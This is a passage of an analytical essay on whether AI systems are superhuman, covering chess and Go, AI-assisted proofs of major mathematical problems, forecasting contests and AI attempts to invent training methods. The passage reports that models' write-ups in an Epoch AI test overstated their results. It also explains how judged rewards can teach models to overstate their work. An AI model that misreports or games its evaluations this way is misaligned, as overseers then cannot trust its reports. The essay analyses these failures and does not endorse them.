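Ratings also understate differences in skill between very strong players, because a player can make small mistakes in chess and still draw. Suppose a perfect player meets an engine that draws 49 games out of 50 and loses the other. The perfect player scores 51 per cent, which is a lead of only 7 Elo points, even if it understands chess far better. The figure of 3,600 therefore depends partly on how easy it is to draw at chess.

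Engine testers often start games from unbalanced openings because the best programs would otherwise draw almost every time. Handicap games also reveal some of the difference in strength that draws hide. A version of the engine Leela Chess Zero has beaten grandmasters at fast chess after starting without a knight. Computers have also calculated perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. Some of these positions have forced wins that take more than 500 moves, which no grandmaster could find.

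In chess, the machine is rated 700 points above the best humans, which is enough for it to win nearly every game against them. Vinding is right that the best humans are most of the way up the rating scale, and he acknowledges that chess is a limited game.

### Go

Differences in skill are easier to see in Go than in chess, because the usual scoring rules give White an extra half-point, which almost rules out draws. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. The next year its successor AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games, beat that version by 100 games to none. DeepMind's tests rated AlphaGo at 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. With a gap that large, the weaker program would win about one game in 4,000. Go therefore left room for at least 1,400 points of improvement over a program that had already beaten a human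 champion, twice the room that Vinding finds in chess.

Go programs also crossed the human range much faster than chess programs did. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, and by January 2017 an improved version had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Programs therefore don't always move through the human range as slowly as they did in chess.

Even so, a Go program that is far better than any human on average can still fail where an ordinary club player would not. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to capture a large group of KataGo's stones by slowly encircling it, a trick that a human opponent would notice. A strong amateur who studied the trick won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

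### The Navier–Stokes problem

Research mathematics is much more open-ended than games, which have fixed rules and a clear winner. But a computer can check a finished proof if someone writes it in a language such as Lean. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous unsolved problems. The mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to The Week's *Proof*.

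One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can, even though viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth the motion out. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid throughout, and a vortex spirals inward and stretches out, so that its core shrinks and speeds up while its energy stays finite. The hard part was making enormous terms in the equations cancel so exactly that only a smooth force remained.

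OpenAI gave the problem to groups of AI agents running on an unreleased model. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. About 100 agents first spent roughly 50 hours settling a related question about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to this one, showed them that result, and passed the most useful findings from each group to the rest. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

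If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total, or about 40 per second for each agent, perhaps a dozen times as fast as a person talks. Most of the advantage therefore came from the number of agents and from working around the clock, and less came from speed.

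People came up with the general approach. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that the outside force, which others had often overlooked, might be enough to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been developing that approach for about a year with the help of language models. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI's system benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw it, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

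The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) quotes Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University, who felt "awe and amazement" but said the agents were following a programme others had developed over many years. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford still saw no "leaps of creativity" of the kind that create new mathematics.

A month later OpenAI released hundreds more results. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given a model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single standard prompt. The model produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, using an average of three hours' computing per solution. Three manuscripts that lacked Lean proofs were soon withdrawn. *Slopocalypse*, a blog post, complains that the write-ups are sloppy and that solving problems is only a proxy for new understanding, which is what matters. No mathematician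 could have attempted so many problems across so many fields, but the model failed to solve most of them.

### A proof that experts have followed

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, posed by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis in 2008, concerns how much less of its input a quantum computer needs to read than an ordinary one. If a quantum computer reads the input T times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input's bits. If the conjecture is true, any such polynomial that varies a fair amount from one input to another depends strongly on some single bit. An ordinary computer could then read that bit, substitute its value, find the next influential bit and repeat until little variation is left. On most inputs, it could therefore get a good answer without reading exponentially more than the quantum computer.

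David Turturean of the startup Physical Superintelligence built a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model, gave it the problem and checked its output. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the system found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. The proof builds on earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Its key step is a new inequality, which the system derived by using determinants to pair up strings of bits.

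Aaronson reported in November that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, he does not fully understand the proof himself but is satisfied that it is correct.

Specialists could follow the machine's idea within weeks, although none of them had found it in 18 years. So the machine's lead over them is unlike our lead over chimpanzees, who cannot follow human mathematics at all.

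### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily located ones, lie on a single line. This tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any given size can differ from the value given by a known formula. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge published a proof, written as 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Two groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day.

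In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes at length from Alpöge's account of who contributed what to the work. Alpöge contributed the plan to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a toy version of the problem, and he steered Claude to the right setting for the real one. Then, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe."

The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as ten zeros, there are at most 100 solutions. For whole numbers, there is no obvious way to count a zero many times. Claude proposed replacing the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts,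 operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

The enormous length of the original proof is a poor measure of how hard the idea is. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers found the final argument needed only 6.6 per cent of it. The rest consisted of tools, including much established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines within five days.

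Human understanding lags behind the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the central argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. But his fuller account, written with the help of three AI systems, was still incomplete at 265 pages, Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. Within a few weeks of the proof's release, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That was too soon to tell whether any of the proof is beyond people or they just need more time.

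People may also have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis themselves. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI, that takes a completely different approach. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Brian Conrad, once Masullo's doctoral adviser, calls the proof credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it is not fit for submission. If Masullo completes it, the hypothesis was within reach of one very determined person. He has spent almost 12 years on it, while Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

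### Speed, numbers or better ideas

In March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the remark. In October he thought the problem was beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a possible date. Rubinstein's outline describes a surprising link between the primes and elliptic curves, which at least sounds like the kind of connection Tao had in mind.

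Jonathan Keating of Oxford also contrasted this proof with OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. He told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, that the earlier proof used many things that people had "toyed with" but had not managed to put together, while the new one seemed at first glance to have "completely different ingredients". Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the new proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique.

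Numbers, speed and a very wide knowledge of existing methods can mostly explain the Navier–Stokes result and OpenAI's October release. The Aaronson–Ambainis and Riemann proofs contain steps that mathematicians would call good ideas if a colleague had suggested them. These explanations overlap, because a system that tries far more approaches will sometimes find one that looks inspired. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Most experts had believed the conjecture and tried to prove it, while the model kept looking for a counterexample. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom's explanation that AI combines "superhuman levels of patience" with a command of many techniques.

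Human guidance also makes it harder to tell what the machines achieved alone. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". But most of the October results came from one standard prompt, so skilled guidance is not always necessary.

Tao said in September that he was "completely overwhelmed with an existential crisis in my field". He also regretted that solving a problem this way can lose the insights and collaborations that normally come with it. According to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026), Aaronson wrote in November that events felt like the start of an AI singularity, and he hoped it would be limited to "our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems".

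### Forecasting

Forecasters answer questions about politics, economics and technology from incomplete evidence, with no way to prove their answers in advance. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines. No AI had won it before.

The results are less dramatic when teams are compared. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points. On the logarithmic scale that Metaculus normally uses, a 20-point lead is equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 61 per cent when the other side gives it 50 per cent, while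 a 0.26-point lead is equivalent to giving it about 50.1 per cent.

The results are compatible because the Cup ranks individual entrants, and luck affects who comes first. A team whose members make different errors is also harder to beat than most of its members. The machines have therefore caught up with good human teams but have not clearly passed them. Both sides may also be reaching the same limit, if nobody could predict much of what they still get wrong. The next few rounds should help show whether the bots keep improving or stay level with the professionals.

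Neither people nor machines foresaw the progress in mathematics. After the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10 per cent chance that another of the Clay Institute's problems would be solved by the end of 2026. Shortly before the Riemann hypothesis announcement, someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within 40 days. Claude gave a probability of 0.05 per cent and described any figure above 0.5 per cent as badly miscalibrated.

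### Inventing a training method

AI systems have done much worse at some parts of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. The models had not seen the human method, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

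Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their scores are poor evidence of invention, and their failure to solve the task fully is more surprising. The test covers only one method, which was chosen because humans had succeeded with it. Many human research teams would also fail to match a particular good idea on demand.

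*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports a similar weakness. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, including writing and running the experiments, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The agents fell short in deciding which experiments mattered and what the results meant.

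Superintelligence requires a large lead in virtually all domains, and DeepMind's definition requires beating large groups of experts. A machine arguably beat an entire field on one problem, Navier–Stokes, which mathematicians had worked on for about 90 years. But no current system has a comparable lead in forecasting, and the systems Epoch tested did much worse than people on its task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this combination of superhuman strengths and surprising failures "strange intelligence".

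### Whether the gaps will close

One view is that machines will also outperform the best humans in the areas where they are now weak, only later. Henry Yuen, a quantum computing theorist, proved part of a result about quantum games in 2016 and left the stronger version open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he describes trying GPT-5.5 on it in the summer of 2026, without much progress. About a month later, OpenAI had a proof from an internal model. The gap between AI and human forecasters closed almost as abruptly. In 2025, a list of AI's permanent weaknesses might well have included both research mathematics and forecasting.

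Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results can be verified and open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

Part of the reason for this wide gap is how developers train models. A model can attempt a million mathematical problems, and a program can reward it each time the answer or proof is right. Nobody can automatically score the choice of a research question in this way, because its value may not be clear for years. If a human or another model gives the rewards, the model being trained may learn to produce work that looks good to the judge, and an overstated write-up can earn the same reward as a real discovery.

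The history of astronomy shows how slow feedback on a theory can be. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, points out that Copernicus's model of the solar system, with its circular orbits, made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's. A system rewarded only for accuracy would have kept Ptolemy's model. People had to judge that the less accurate theory was more promising, long before Kepler's ellipses made it more accurate.

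Yudkowsky accepted much of this distinction in his reaction to the Riemann proof. He wrote that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", but he included making better AI among those things. The models did badly on Epoch's task even though anyone can measure how well a training method works, so being testable is not enough. Each experiment in AI research takes time and money, while a mathematical agent can discard thousands of bad ideas using little of either. The time and money needed for each check may therefore matter as much as whether a check exists.

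Both forecasts are about systems people know how to train. Human scientists learn to judge open-ended work from slow, sparse and often misleading feedback, so some process can produce that skill. Nothing in these results suggests that the best humans are as good at it as any mind could be.
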